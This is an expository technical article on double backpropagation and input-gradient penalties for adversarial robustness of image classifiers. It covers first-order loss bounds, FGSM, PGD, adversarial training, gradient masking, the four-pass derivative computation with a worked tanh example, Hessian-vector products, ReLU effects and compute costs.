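# Double backpropagation and training penalties on input sensitivity: what they cost and how some defences avoid second derivatives

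## Input sensitivity, gradients and adversarial training

Double backpropagation trains a neural network with a penalty that itself contains a derivative. The penalty usually measures input sensitivity, which is how much the network's loss (a score of how wrong its answer is) changes when the input changes slightly. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the technique in 1991 to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on data outside the training set. Researchers later used it as a defence, because by 2014 they had found that image classifiers with excellent test accuracy would mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Making the loss less sensitive to the input was a natural remedy to try.

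Training with a penalty on the input gradient involves second derivatives, which require extra time, memory and software support. Several later defences therefore approximate the penalty or use less demanding methods intended to have a similar effect.

### The forward pass, the backward pass and the derivatives

In the forward pass, a network's input goes through the first layer, the resulting values (the activations) go through the second, and so on until the loss is computed. The backward pass starts from the loss and goes through the same layers in reverse, applying the chain rule at each one. This requires the activations, because the slope of a curved function depends on the point at which it is evaluated. A unit that computed σ(z) in the forward pass, for example, needs the stored value of z in the backward pass, as a worked example in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025)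 illustrates. The software has to keep all these values until the backward pass ends. Memory use therefore grows with their number, according to *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021).

Backpropagation, also known as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, gives the derivative of one number with respect to a very large number of quantities in a single backward pass. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) stresses this advantage.

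Those quantities include the weights, the numbers the network learns, and can also include the input. The parameter gradient holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and ordinary training uses it to update them. The input gradient holds the derivatives of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For a colour image, it has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

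Three more derivatives come up repeatedly, and the smallest possible network is enough to show how they differ. It has one weight w, one input x and the output wx, and its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer. If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, the output is 6 and the loss is 2.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivative of the loss with respect to the input | w(wx − y) = 6 |
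| Parameter gradient | Derivative of the loss with respect to the weights | x(wx − y) = 4 |
| Jacobian | Derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate | w = 3 |
| Input Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of input coordinates; measures curvature | w² = 9 |
| Mixed second derivative | Derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights | 2wx − y = 8 |

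An input-gradient penalty is computationally demanding because of the mixed second derivative, which measures how the input gradient changes with the weights. A training step needs this information to adjust the weights so that the input gradient shrinks. Double backpropagation obtains it by running backpropagation through a computation that already contains a backward pass.

The matrices in the table are very large for real networks. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, and each image has 150,528 input coordinates at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. For a single image, the Jacobian would have about 150 million entries and the input Hessian more than 22 billion. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that one rarely needs the full Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can compute the product of either matrix with a chosen vector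 without building the matrix itself.

### The first-order argument for a penalty

Write L(x) for the loss at input x, g for the input gradient there, and δ for a small change to the input. Close to x, the loss looks like its tangent:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, which is an L-infinity bound. The attacker maximises g · δ by moving every coordinate the full distance ε, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative. Each coordinate then contributes ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so the total rise is ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of those absolute values. If ε instead bounds the Euclidean length of δ, the best attack points δ along g, and the rise is ε‖g‖₂.

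*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the Lp norm can raise the loss by at most ε times the Lq norm of the input gradient, where Lq is the dual norm of Lp (1/p + 1/q = 1).

A common test on ImageNet sets ε = 4/255. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that this lets every pixel value move independently by up to 4 units on a scale from 0 to 255. If the input gradient has an L1 norm of 100, the predicted rise in the loss is 4/255 × 100, or about 1.57. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so a rise of 1.57 divides that probability by about 4.8, for example from 90% to 19%.

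Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss. If the norm of 100 is spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates, moving each one up or down by 4/255 at random typically shifts the loss by about 0.004, because the contributions mostly cancel, whereas the attacker's all have the same sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) already made this point for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n weights of average magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input value moves by more than ε.

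The argument is a reason to add the dual norm of the input gradient to the training loss, and measurements fit it reasonably well. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared two versions of Swin-B, a transformer network for images. The average L1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 in the ordinary version and 37 in one trained to resist attacks. Within the resistant version, the norm averaged 11 on images where an attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. These results are correlational, but the same group also trained on the penalty itself and showed that small gradients contribute to robustness.

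The estimate fails when the loss is curved. The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the input Hessian. Suppose s is the vector of gradient signs and the curvature along it, sᵀHs, is 10,000. At ε = 4/255 the extra term is 1.23, so the loss rises by 2.80 instead of 1.57. The estimate is worse at an input where the gradient is zero. The estimated rise and the gradient penalty are then both zero, but the same curvature still raises the loss by 1.23.

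Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, bound the loss under any perturbation of size up to ε. The bound is L(x), plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g, plus an error term ω(ε), the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the tangent estimate. Small gradients therefore guarantee robustness only if the clean loss is also well below the level at which mistakes begin and ω(ε) is small.

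The size of the error depends heavily on the network. Qin and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for networks trained on attacked images. With one or two attack steps per training image, the gap between the loss and its tangent estimate was of the order of 10. With four or more steps it was about 0.1. (Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.) Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, but it would be risky to assume this for every network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average input-Hessian norm of around a million in the ordinary Swin transformer, with enormous variation between images, compared with less than 1 in the robust versions. On at least some images, a tangent is a very poor guide to how an undefended network behaves at 4/255.

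### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a correctly classified input that stays within a set bound and makes the classifier choose a wrong class. Searching directly for such a change is awkward, so most attacks try to increase the loss instead.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes the attacker's best move from the tangent argument and applies it once:

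x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

Here ∇ₓL(x) is the input gradient g. FGSM needs only one input gradient, and for logistic regression, a linear classifier, it finds the exact worst case. It also causes many errors in deeper models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

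xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))]

The projection Π moves the result back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss, at least if the loss does not curve too sharply.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to produce training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, where the worst case for each example is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. In practice, a few PGD steps search for that perturbation, and the weights are then updated as usual on the perturbed input. This needs no second derivatives because the update treats the perturbation as a constant. The paper's networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest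 attacks it tested.

According to Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, adversarial training is still the standard for comparison nearly a decade later, and the main complaint is still the amount of computation it needs. They put this at roughly K times that of ordinary training for K attack steps. For a Swin transformer with three attack steps, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that each training step took 3.9 times as long as an ordinary one. That is about what we would expect, since three passes build the attack and a fourth updates the weights.

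To first order, adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs is the same as adding an L1 penalty on the input gradient g to the loss. The tangent estimate of the FGSM loss is L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, so averaging it with the clean loss L(x) gives L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this equivalence for general norms. The two methods differ where the loss is curved, and PGD training has the advantage there because it evaluates the loss away from the clean input.

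### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD both follow the input gradient. A network can therefore defeat them through gradient masking, where its gradients don't lead to harmful perturbations even though these still exist near the input.

A classifier's gradient can vanish simply because of the scale of its outputs. Multiplying the raw output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it moves the probability of the top class towards 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss towards zero. If the constant is large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant. Ross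 and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, saw the same problem in networks defended by distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. FGSM often left the images unchanged, yet perturbations made for other networks fooled the distilled ones.

A bumpy loss surface has a similar effect, since the local slope is then a poor indicator of where the loss is high. Qin and colleagues saw this in networks trained against attacks that were too weak.

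Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. Masking still occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a "spiky" loss surface in a recent defence and concludes that existing tests would have exposed the masking.

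Gradient penalties are especially suspect here because they shrink the gradients that the attacks rely on, so a convincing test has to include attacks that don't use gradients. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by the rescaling trick. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under all four attacks.

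When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. A good score is decent evidence against gradient masking, but the model may still be vulnerable to attacks that AutoAttack doesn't include.

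### Two meanings of "Hessian-free"

Papers on cheap training methods often use the phrase "Hessian-free", and they use it in two incompatible ways. In the older usage, which *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) follows, a method is Hessian-free if it never forms the Hessian matrix. It may still use Hessian-vector products, each of which costs a small multiple of an ordinary gradient. Second derivatives are very much involved, then, and only the matrix is missing. (The Hessian in that literature is usually the one with respect to the weights, which adds to the confusion.)

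Work on bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem sits inside another, tends to use "Hessian-free" more strictly. In *On the Convergence Theory for Hessian-Free Bilevel Algorithms*, Sow, Ji and Liang (2021) use Hessian-free methods to avoid the computation that Hessian-vector products require as well. One way to do this is with a finite difference, which estimates a derivative from values at two points a small step h apart. The algorithm in *Achieving O(ε^-1.5) Complexity in Hessian/Jacobian-free Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023) replaces the products with finite differences and computes no second derivatives.

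Double backpropagation is Hessian-free only in the older sense that it never builds a Hessian; it still uses second derivatives. Defences that avoid double backpropagation are Hessian-free in a stricter sense, because they update the weights with ordinary backward passes alone. "First-order training step" is a clearer name for such an update. Using a finite difference does not guarantee a first-order step. An ordinary backward pass is enough if the penalty compares the loss at two fixed points, but if it compares the input gradient at two points, training still has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the weights, which requires double backpropagation.

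## Drucker and LeCun's penalty and how double backpropagation computes its gradient

Double backpropagation began as a way to make character recognisers more accurate. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, started from the idea that a network generalises better if small changes to its input barely change its output. (A slightly smudged 7 is still a 7.) They added a second term to the training error, a function of the Jacobian, and minimised the sum. According to Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, the added term is the squared length of the input gradient g. For one training example the objective is then

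L(x) + λR, with R = ½‖g‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ½ only makes the derivative tidier.

By the chain rule, the input gradient is g = Jᵀe, where J is the Jacobian and e holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the loss ½(f − y)², e is the error f − y. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) show in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that e is similar for the cross-entropy loss, where it equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others).

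The penalty shrinks as the network fits its training data, even if the Jacobian stays large. Varga and colleagues suspected this was why they had to tune λ carefully. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that for linear models with a squared error, the penalty is zero at every perfect fit, including one that relies entirely on a feature the designer wanted the model to ignore.

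### What the penalty did for generalisation

The journal version, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992), reports a significant improvement with several architectures and test sets. The gains were clearest for architectures that already did very well with ordinary backpropagation. Double backpropagation also produced smaller weights, and the units operated more often in their linear region, the middle of the activation curve, where output is nearly proportional to input.

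A network could reduce its input gradient either by shrinking its weights or by pushing units such as tanh into the flat part of their curve, which they reach for large inputs. The second way works only for some inputs. For example, tanh(3x) has a slope of 0.03 at x = 1 but a slope of 3 at x = 0. Flake and Pearlmutter describe the same problem, noting that large weights saturate a unit but also give it an extremely large derivative near the centre of its transition. With a varied training set, some examples will probably fall near that centre, so small weights are the safer way to keep the penalty low.

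Varga and colleagues later found that, without weight decay (a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights), a stronger gradient penalty gave smaller weights, as in 1992. With weight decay, a stronger gradient penalty gave larger weights, at least until λ reached about 20 and accuracy collapsed. Small weights are therefore not a reliable sign that the gradient penalty is working.

Flake and Pearlmutter regard double backpropagation as a combination of weight decay and training on noisy inputs. Weight decay limits the first derivatives in a model that is linear in its weights. In a nonlinear network, large weights don't always mean large derivatives, so weight decay can penalize weights that don't make the output sensitive to the input. Training with noise discourages sensitivity more directly, but it relies on random samples. The gradient penalty restricts the derivative itself, without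 sampling.

Drucker and LeCun had to work out the gradients by hand, and Varga and colleagues note that this and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. Modern software let Varga and colleagues test the idea on larger networks. They trained a small convolutional network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, on ten different samples of 2,000 MNIST digits. Average test accuracy was 97.25% with no further regularisation, 97.40% with weight decay and 97.95% with the gradient penalty. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a residual network's accuracy went from 55.6% to 57.5% with the penalty, although the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the best setting gave 94.1% instead of 93.7%, in a single run. The penalty seems to help generalisation, mostly when data is scarce.

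The penalty measures the gradient only at the training points, so a flexible network could be flat at each of them and jump in between. Varga and colleagues tested this on 100 noisy points from the curve sin(5x), mainly with a related penalty on the network's output. The fitted curve became smoother everywhere as the penalty grew, and the loss-gradient penalty gave very similar curves. The network was capable of fitting a curve with flat steps, since it learned one when they duplicated every training point a tiny distance away with the same target value. But gradient descent didn't find such a curve when only the penalty encouraged flatness. This example is one-dimensional and doesn't show what happens between photographs.

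### The derivative that training needs

Training requires the derivative of R with respect to every weight. Since R is half the sum of the squared entries of g, the chain rule gives, for weight wₖ,

∂R/∂wₖ = Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂wₖ

Each ∂gᵢ/∂wₖ is an entry of the mixed second derivative, which we can write as a matrix M with one row for each input coordinate and one column for each weight. In matrix form the result is short:

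∇R = Mᵀg

In the one-weight example from the previous section, the input gradient was 6 and the mixed second derivative was 8. The penalty is therefore ½ × 6² = 18, and its derivative with respect to the weight is 6 × 8 = 48.

For a real network, M is far too large to build. With 150,528 input coordinates and 25 million weights, it would have almost 4 trillion entries. The product Mᵀg has only 25 million, the same number as an ordinary parameter gradient, and double backpropagation computes it without forming M. As Fel and colleagues describe, automatic differentiation software records the backward pass that produces the gradient as a computation in its own right, reduces the result to a single number, and runs a second backward pass from that number.

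Other penalties need only a different vector in place of g. For the L1 norm ‖g‖₁, which matches an L-infinity attack, the derivative is Mᵀsign(g) where no entry of g is zero. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) covers a wide family of penalties in this way. They have the form p(Jᵀv), where v is a vector with one entry per output and p is a function that returns a single number. Setting v = e and p to the squared length gives Drucker and LeCun's penalty. Setting v to 1 for one output and 0 for the rest gives a penalty on that output's gradient.

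### One network of twice the depth

At each layer, a backward pass multiplies by a transposed weight matrix and then by the slopes of the activation function. These are the same kinds of operation as in a forward pass, so we can treat the forward pass followed by the backward pass as a single network of twice the depth. This network takes x as input and outputs g, and ordinary backpropagation through it gives the derivative of any function of g. Etmann credits this view to Drucker and LeCun.

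Every weight matrix occurs twice in the longer network, once in the original forward half and once, transposed, in the half that came from the backward pass. Its gradient is the sum of the contributions from both places. Links also cross between the halves, because the backward half uses the slopes σ′(z) and each z comes from the forward half. Changing an early weight changes later values of z, and therefore the slopes and g, so any method that ignores these links computes the wrong gradient.

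The derivatives flow through the longer network in reverse. They first go up from the input layer to the output layer through the half that came from the backward pass, then back down through the forward half.

### The four passes

Etmann derives the full formulas for networks of any depth, whereas the 1992 paper covered a single hidden layer. In a fully connected network, layer j multiplies the previous layer's activations by Wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies the activation function σ. With ⊙ for entrywise multiplication, the four passes are as follows.

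| Pass | Direction | Computation at layer j | Stored values it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Input to output | zⱼ = Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ, then xⱼ = σ(zⱼ) | None |
| Backward | Output to input | vⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ uⱼ, then uⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀvⱼ | zⱼ |
| Backward-backward | Input to output | qⱼ = Wⱼpⱼ₋₁, then pⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ qⱼ | zⱼ and g |
| Forward-backward | Output to input | sⱼ = σ″(zⱼ) ⊙ qⱼ ⊙ uⱼ + σ′(zⱼ) ⊙ rⱼ, then rⱼ₋₁ = Wⱼᵀsⱼ | zⱼ, uⱼ and qⱼ |

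The forward pass computes the network's output and loss. It has to keep every zⱼ and xⱼ.

The backward pass computes uⱼ and vⱼ, the derivatives of the loss with respect to xⱼ and zⱼ. At the input, u₀ is the input gradient g, which is used to compute the penalty. These values also give the ordinary parameter gradient of the loss, which is vⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ for the weights of layer j. Drucker and LeCun's penalty can therefore use the same backward pass as normal training, whereas a penalty on something other than the loss gradient needs a separate one.

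The backward-backward pass differentiates the penalty R through the backward pass, computing pⱼ and qⱼ, the derivatives of R with respect to uⱼ and vⱼ. It starts from p₀, the derivative of R with respect to g, which is g when R = ½‖g‖², and runs from the input to the output, multiplying by the untransposed weights. For this penalty, it sends the input gradient through the network as if it were an input, but without biases and with each activation function replaced by multiplication by its slope at the stored zⱼ.

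The forward-backward pass differentiates through the original forward pass to compute rⱼ and sⱼ, the derivatives of R with respect to xⱼ and zⱼ. The derivative sⱼ has two terms because zⱼ affects the penalty in two ways. First, zⱼ sets the slope σ′(zⱼ) used in the backward pass, and the second derivative σ″ measures how that slope changes. Second, zⱼ feeds into the later layers, and rⱼ accounts for their effect on the penalty.

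The starting value at the output layer depends on the loss. With a linear output and half the squared error, it is the last q. With softmax (which turns output scores into probabilities) and cross-entropy, it is π ⊙ q − π(π · q), where π is the vector of predicted probabilities.

Once the passes are complete, the penalty's gradients for layer j are

∇R for Wⱼ = vⱼpⱼ₋₁ᵀ + sⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ

∇R for bⱼ = sⱼ

The two terms for the weights correspond to the two places where Wⱼ occurs in the longer network. Computing them requires xⱼ₋₁, vⱼ and pⱼ₋₁ as well as the values in the table, so the software has to keep most of the results of the first two passes until the end, which accounts for much of the extra memory.

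In practice nobody needs to program these formulas. In the short PyTorch example that Fel and colleagues give, the first gradient call includes a setting that makes the software record the backward pass. A normal backward call on the total loss then computes its gradient with respect to the weights. Without this setting, the software detaches the first gradient (treats it as a constant), so the penalty has no effect on the weights. The formulas are still useful because they show which parts of the gradient disappear for a given activation function or output.

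### A worked example

The smallest network with a curved activation has one hidden tanh unit and a linear output, f = w₂ tanh(w₁x), without biases. The loss is ½(f − y)². In this example, x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and y = 0. The hidden unit's input is z₁ = w₁x = 0.5, where tanh has a value of 0.4621, a slope of 0.7864 and a second derivative of −0.7269. The values below come from unrounded intermediate results.

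| Pass | Values in the order of computation |
|---|---|
| Forward | z₁ = 0.5; x₁ = 0.4621; f = 2 × 0.4621 = 0.9242 |
| Backward | v₂ = f − y = 0.9242; u₁ = 2 × 0.9242 = 1.8485; v₁ = 0.7864 × 1.8485 = 1.4537; g = 0.5 × 1.4537 = 0.7269 |
| Backward-backward | p₀ = g = 0.7269; q₁ = 0.5 × 0.7269 = 0.3634; p₁ = 0.7864 × 0.3634 = 0.2858; q₂ = 2 × 0.2858 = 0.5716 |
| Forward-backward | s₂ = q₂ = 0.5716; r₁ = 2 × 0.5716 = 1.1433; s₁ = −0.7269 × 0.3634 × 1.8485 + 0.7864 × 1.1433 = 0.4108 |

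The input gradient is about 0.727, so the penalty R is ½ × 0.727² = 0.2642. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is

v₁p₀ + s₁x = 1.0567 + 0.4108 = 1.467

and its derivative with respect to w₂ is v₂p₁ + s₂x₁ = 0.2642 + 0.2642 = 0.528.

We can check the derivative by lowering w₁ from 0.5 to 0.49. Based on the derivative, the penalty should fall by about 0.0147. Recomputing it gives 0.2496, a reduction of 0.0145.

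In the example, omitting the forward-backward pass would give a derivative of 1.057 for w₁, which is 28% too small. The curvature of tanh contributes −0.488 to s₁. A larger w₁ pushes the unit towards the flat part of the tanh curve, which partly offsets the other ways it increases the network's sensitivity.

### Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector product

The product Mᵀg belongs to a wider class of computations that includes Hessian-vector products. Optimisation methods often use the Hessian H of the loss with respect to the weights, but they usually need only its product with some vector d. In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter (1994) showed how to compute Hd exactly in about the time of one gradient evaluation, without storing the n² entries that H has for n weights.

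The method rests on a simple fact: Hd is the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move in direction d. In symbols,

Hd = lim [∇L(w + rd) − ∇L(w)] / r as r → 0

where ∇L is the parameter gradient. One could choose a small r and compute this difference directly from two gradients. Pearlmutter explains why that is numerically delicate. If r is large, the curvature of the gradient makes the estimate inaccurate. If r is small, adding rd to the weights loses digits, and subtracting two almost identical gradients loses more.

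Pearlmutter takes the limit analytically instead. Each quantity in the forward and backward passes gets a companion, which is its rate of change as the weights move along d. The companion of the weights is d, and the usual product and chain rules give the others. For example, the companion of an activation x = σ(z) is σ′(z) times the companion of z. Working through the forward equations and then the backward equations in their normal order produces the companion of the gradient, which is Hd.

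A second backward pass can also compute Hd, because d is constant and Hd is therefore the gradient of the single number ∇L · d. Pearlmutter notes that Paul Werbos had derived the algorithm this way in 1988, and that the two derivations mirror each other, with the backward pass of the original computation becoming a forward pass in Werbos's version. Double backpropagation uses Werbos's method. *The Autodiff Cookbook*, in the documentation for the widely used differentiation library JAX, includes both methods and describes the combination of forward and reverse mode as the more efficient one.

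Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that practitioners often avoid these products because they assume them to be too computationally demanding.

The input-gradient penalty fits this framework if we treat the inputs and weights as one vector. The Hessian over that vector contains the input Hessian, the weight Hessian and the mixed second derivatives. Multiplying it by a vector with the input gradient g in the input positions and zeros in the weight positions gives Mᵀg in the weight positions. Double backpropagation therefore computes part of a Hessian-vector product.

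### Moving the input instead of the weights

The order of differentiation makes no difference to a smooth function. Differentiating the loss by an input coordinate and then by a weight gives the same number as differentiating by the weight and then by the input coordinate. The product Mᵀg consequently has a second interpretation. It is the rate at which the ordinary parameter gradient changes when the weights stay fixed and the input moves in direction g:

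Mᵀg = lim [∇L(x + rg) − ∇L(x)] / r as r → 0

Here ∇L is again the gradient with respect to the weights. Flake and Pearlmutter use this identity in their J-prop algorithm, which applies Pearlmutter's companions to changes in the input and computes weight gradients for various functions of the Jacobian. Double backpropagation is a special case. In one demonstration, they trained a network with ten hidden tanh units using only gradients of this kind, giving it the derivative of an unknown function at 100 points but none of the function's values. After about 100 iterations, the network matched the derivative very accurately, but not the function itself.

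We can check the identity on the worked example. At x = 1, the parameter gradient for w₁ is 1.4537. Moving the input by r = 0.01 times the input gradient, to 1.00727, changes the parameter gradient to 1.4684. The difference divided by 0.01 is 1.465, close to the exact 1.467, and the estimate used only two ordinary gradients. With r = 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the moved input rounds back to exactly 1, so the estimate is zero.

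Pearlmutter's companions give the same values as the four passes. If the input moves at a rate of 0.7269, then z₁ changes at 0.3634 (q₁ in the backward-backward pass), x₁ at 0.2858 (p₁) and the output at 0.5716 (q₂). The companion of v₁ is 0.4108, which is s₁. The moving-input method and double backpropagation perform the same arithmetic here, although only double backpropagation differentiates a penalty.

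The identity holds for a fixed direction, so the direction must stay constant in this calculation even though it equals the current g, which depends on the weights. Flake and Pearlmutter make the same point about their algorithm, where the chain rule must not be applied to the chosen direction. A programmer who wants ∇R from the product g · d should therefore set d to g and detach it. If d remains attached, the product is ‖g‖² and the gradient is twice as large.

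Detaching the error f − y too would give the wrong gradient, because the penalty depends on the weights through that error. In the worked example, treating the error as a constant reduces the derivative for w₁ from 1.467 to 0.568.

The identity also extends the first-order link with adversarial training to the weight updates. For small λ,

∇L(x) + λMᵀg ≈ ∇L(x + λg)

The left side is the weight gradient of the penalised loss. The right side avoids the penalty's second derivative by changing the input. It is the ordinary weight gradient at an input moved slightly in the direction that increases the loss, with the movement treated as a constant, as in adversarial training. (Attacks normally use a perturbation of fixed size rather than one proportional to g.)

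### ReLU networks

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 or 0, and its second derivative is 0 except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist. The penalty still has a gradient in such a network because the backward pass multiplies by the weights, so the penalty depends on them directly.

For f = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) with the unit switched on, the output is w₁w₂x and its derivative with respect to x is w₁w₂. A penalty of half the square of that derivative is ½w₁²w₂², and the penalty's derivative with respect to w₁ is w₁w₂². This equals 2 when w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, even though the network is linear in x on either side of the ReLU's switching point.

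Fel and colleagues give the general version for a network with a single linear output and a penalty on the output's derivative along a chosen direction d. That derivative is a product of the weight matrices and gates that are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. As in ordinary backpropagation, the penalty's gradient for a layer's weights is a backward signal multiplied by a forward one, but here the forward signal carries d instead of the input, and the whole update is scaled by the current size of the derivative. This is the term vⱼpⱼ₋₁ᵀ in Etmann's formulas.

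The biases get no gradient from such a penalty. A bias shifts a unit's value without changing the slope of an active unit, so it can affect the output's derivative only by switching a unit on or off. Etmann shows that with linear outputs and ReLU units every sⱼ is zero, which removes the bias gradients and makes the forward-backward pass unnecessary. Drucker and LeCun's own penalty does give the biases a gradient, even in a ReLU network, because it includes the error f − y, which depends on them.

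The penalty is also discontinuous. Etmann explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The output is continuous across the borders, but its slope isn't, so the penalty jumps whenever a change in the input or the weights switches a unit on or off. For the network f = 2 · ReLU(0.5x + b) at x = 1, the unit switches at b = −0.5. As b falls past that value, the output's slope drops from 1 to 0 and the penalty drops from 0.5 to 0. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero on either side, so the gradient used in training doesn't reflect the drop.

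Etmann argues that this is less serious in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples and different examples produce jumps at different places. As an illustration, Etmann fits a sine curve with a network of two small hidden layers, then varies one weight and one bias. The penalty's derivatives jump sharply for a single input, but when the penalty is averaged over 256 inputs, the jumps are small and close together, and it looks almost smooth.

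Averaging over a batch makes the jumps smaller, but it doesn't supply the missing derivative. In the example with bias b, suppose that a batch contains 256 different positive inputs. As b falls, their units switch off one by one, and each switch lowers the average penalty by about 0.002. Backpropagation computes the slope between these drops, which is zero, so it misses the overall decline. The computed gradient for the weights similarly leaves out any effect they have on the penalty by switching units on or off.

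Varga and colleagues saw no optimisation problems that they could attribute to the jumps. They guess that a single weight update rarely changes the set of active units much, so the penalty is nearly continuous along the path training takes. Etmann's demonstration is very small and doesn't compare training with ReLU to training with a smooth activation. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used the penalty for robustness on ImageNet, the smoothness of the activation function mattered a great deal.

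## Time, memory and software costs of the second backward pass

Double backpropagation is practical for images only because it never builds a matrix of second derivatives. For one 224 × 224 colour image, the input Hessian has 22.7 billion entries and would take up roughly 91 GB in 32-bit numbers. Storing only half of this symmetric matrix would halve the memory, but each image in a batch has its own Hessian. The mixed second derivative M would take up about 15 TB for a network with 25 million weights. The product Mᵀg, which double backpropagation computes without building M, takes up 100 MB.

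A training step with the penalty still needs about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary step and considerably more memory. It also needs software that can differentiate its own backward pass, which is often the hardest requirement to meet.

### Counting the operations

Etmann counts how many times each method multiplies by a layer's weights or their transpose. These multiplications take up most of the computing time in most networks, especially convolutional ones.

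| Training step | Operations for L layers | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2L − 1 | 99 |
| Drucker and LeCun's penalty | 4L − 1 | 199 |
| Penalty on a gradient other than that of the training loss | 5L − 2 | 248 |
| The same, with linear outputs and ReLU units | 4L − 1 | 199 |

Ordinary training uses L operations in the forward pass and L − 1 in the backward pass, which doesn't need to compute the derivative at the input. Drucker and LeCun's penalty requires that derivative, so its first backward pass uses L operations. The backward-backward pass uses another L, and the forward-backward pass uses L − 1.

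The classical penalty takes less computation than the general case because it shares its first backward pass with the training loss. A penalty on the gradient of a single class score can't share that pass because its own starts from a different vector at the output, so the loss needs L − 1 separate operations. With linear outputs and ReLU units, the forward-backward pass is not needed, which brings the total back to 4L − 1.

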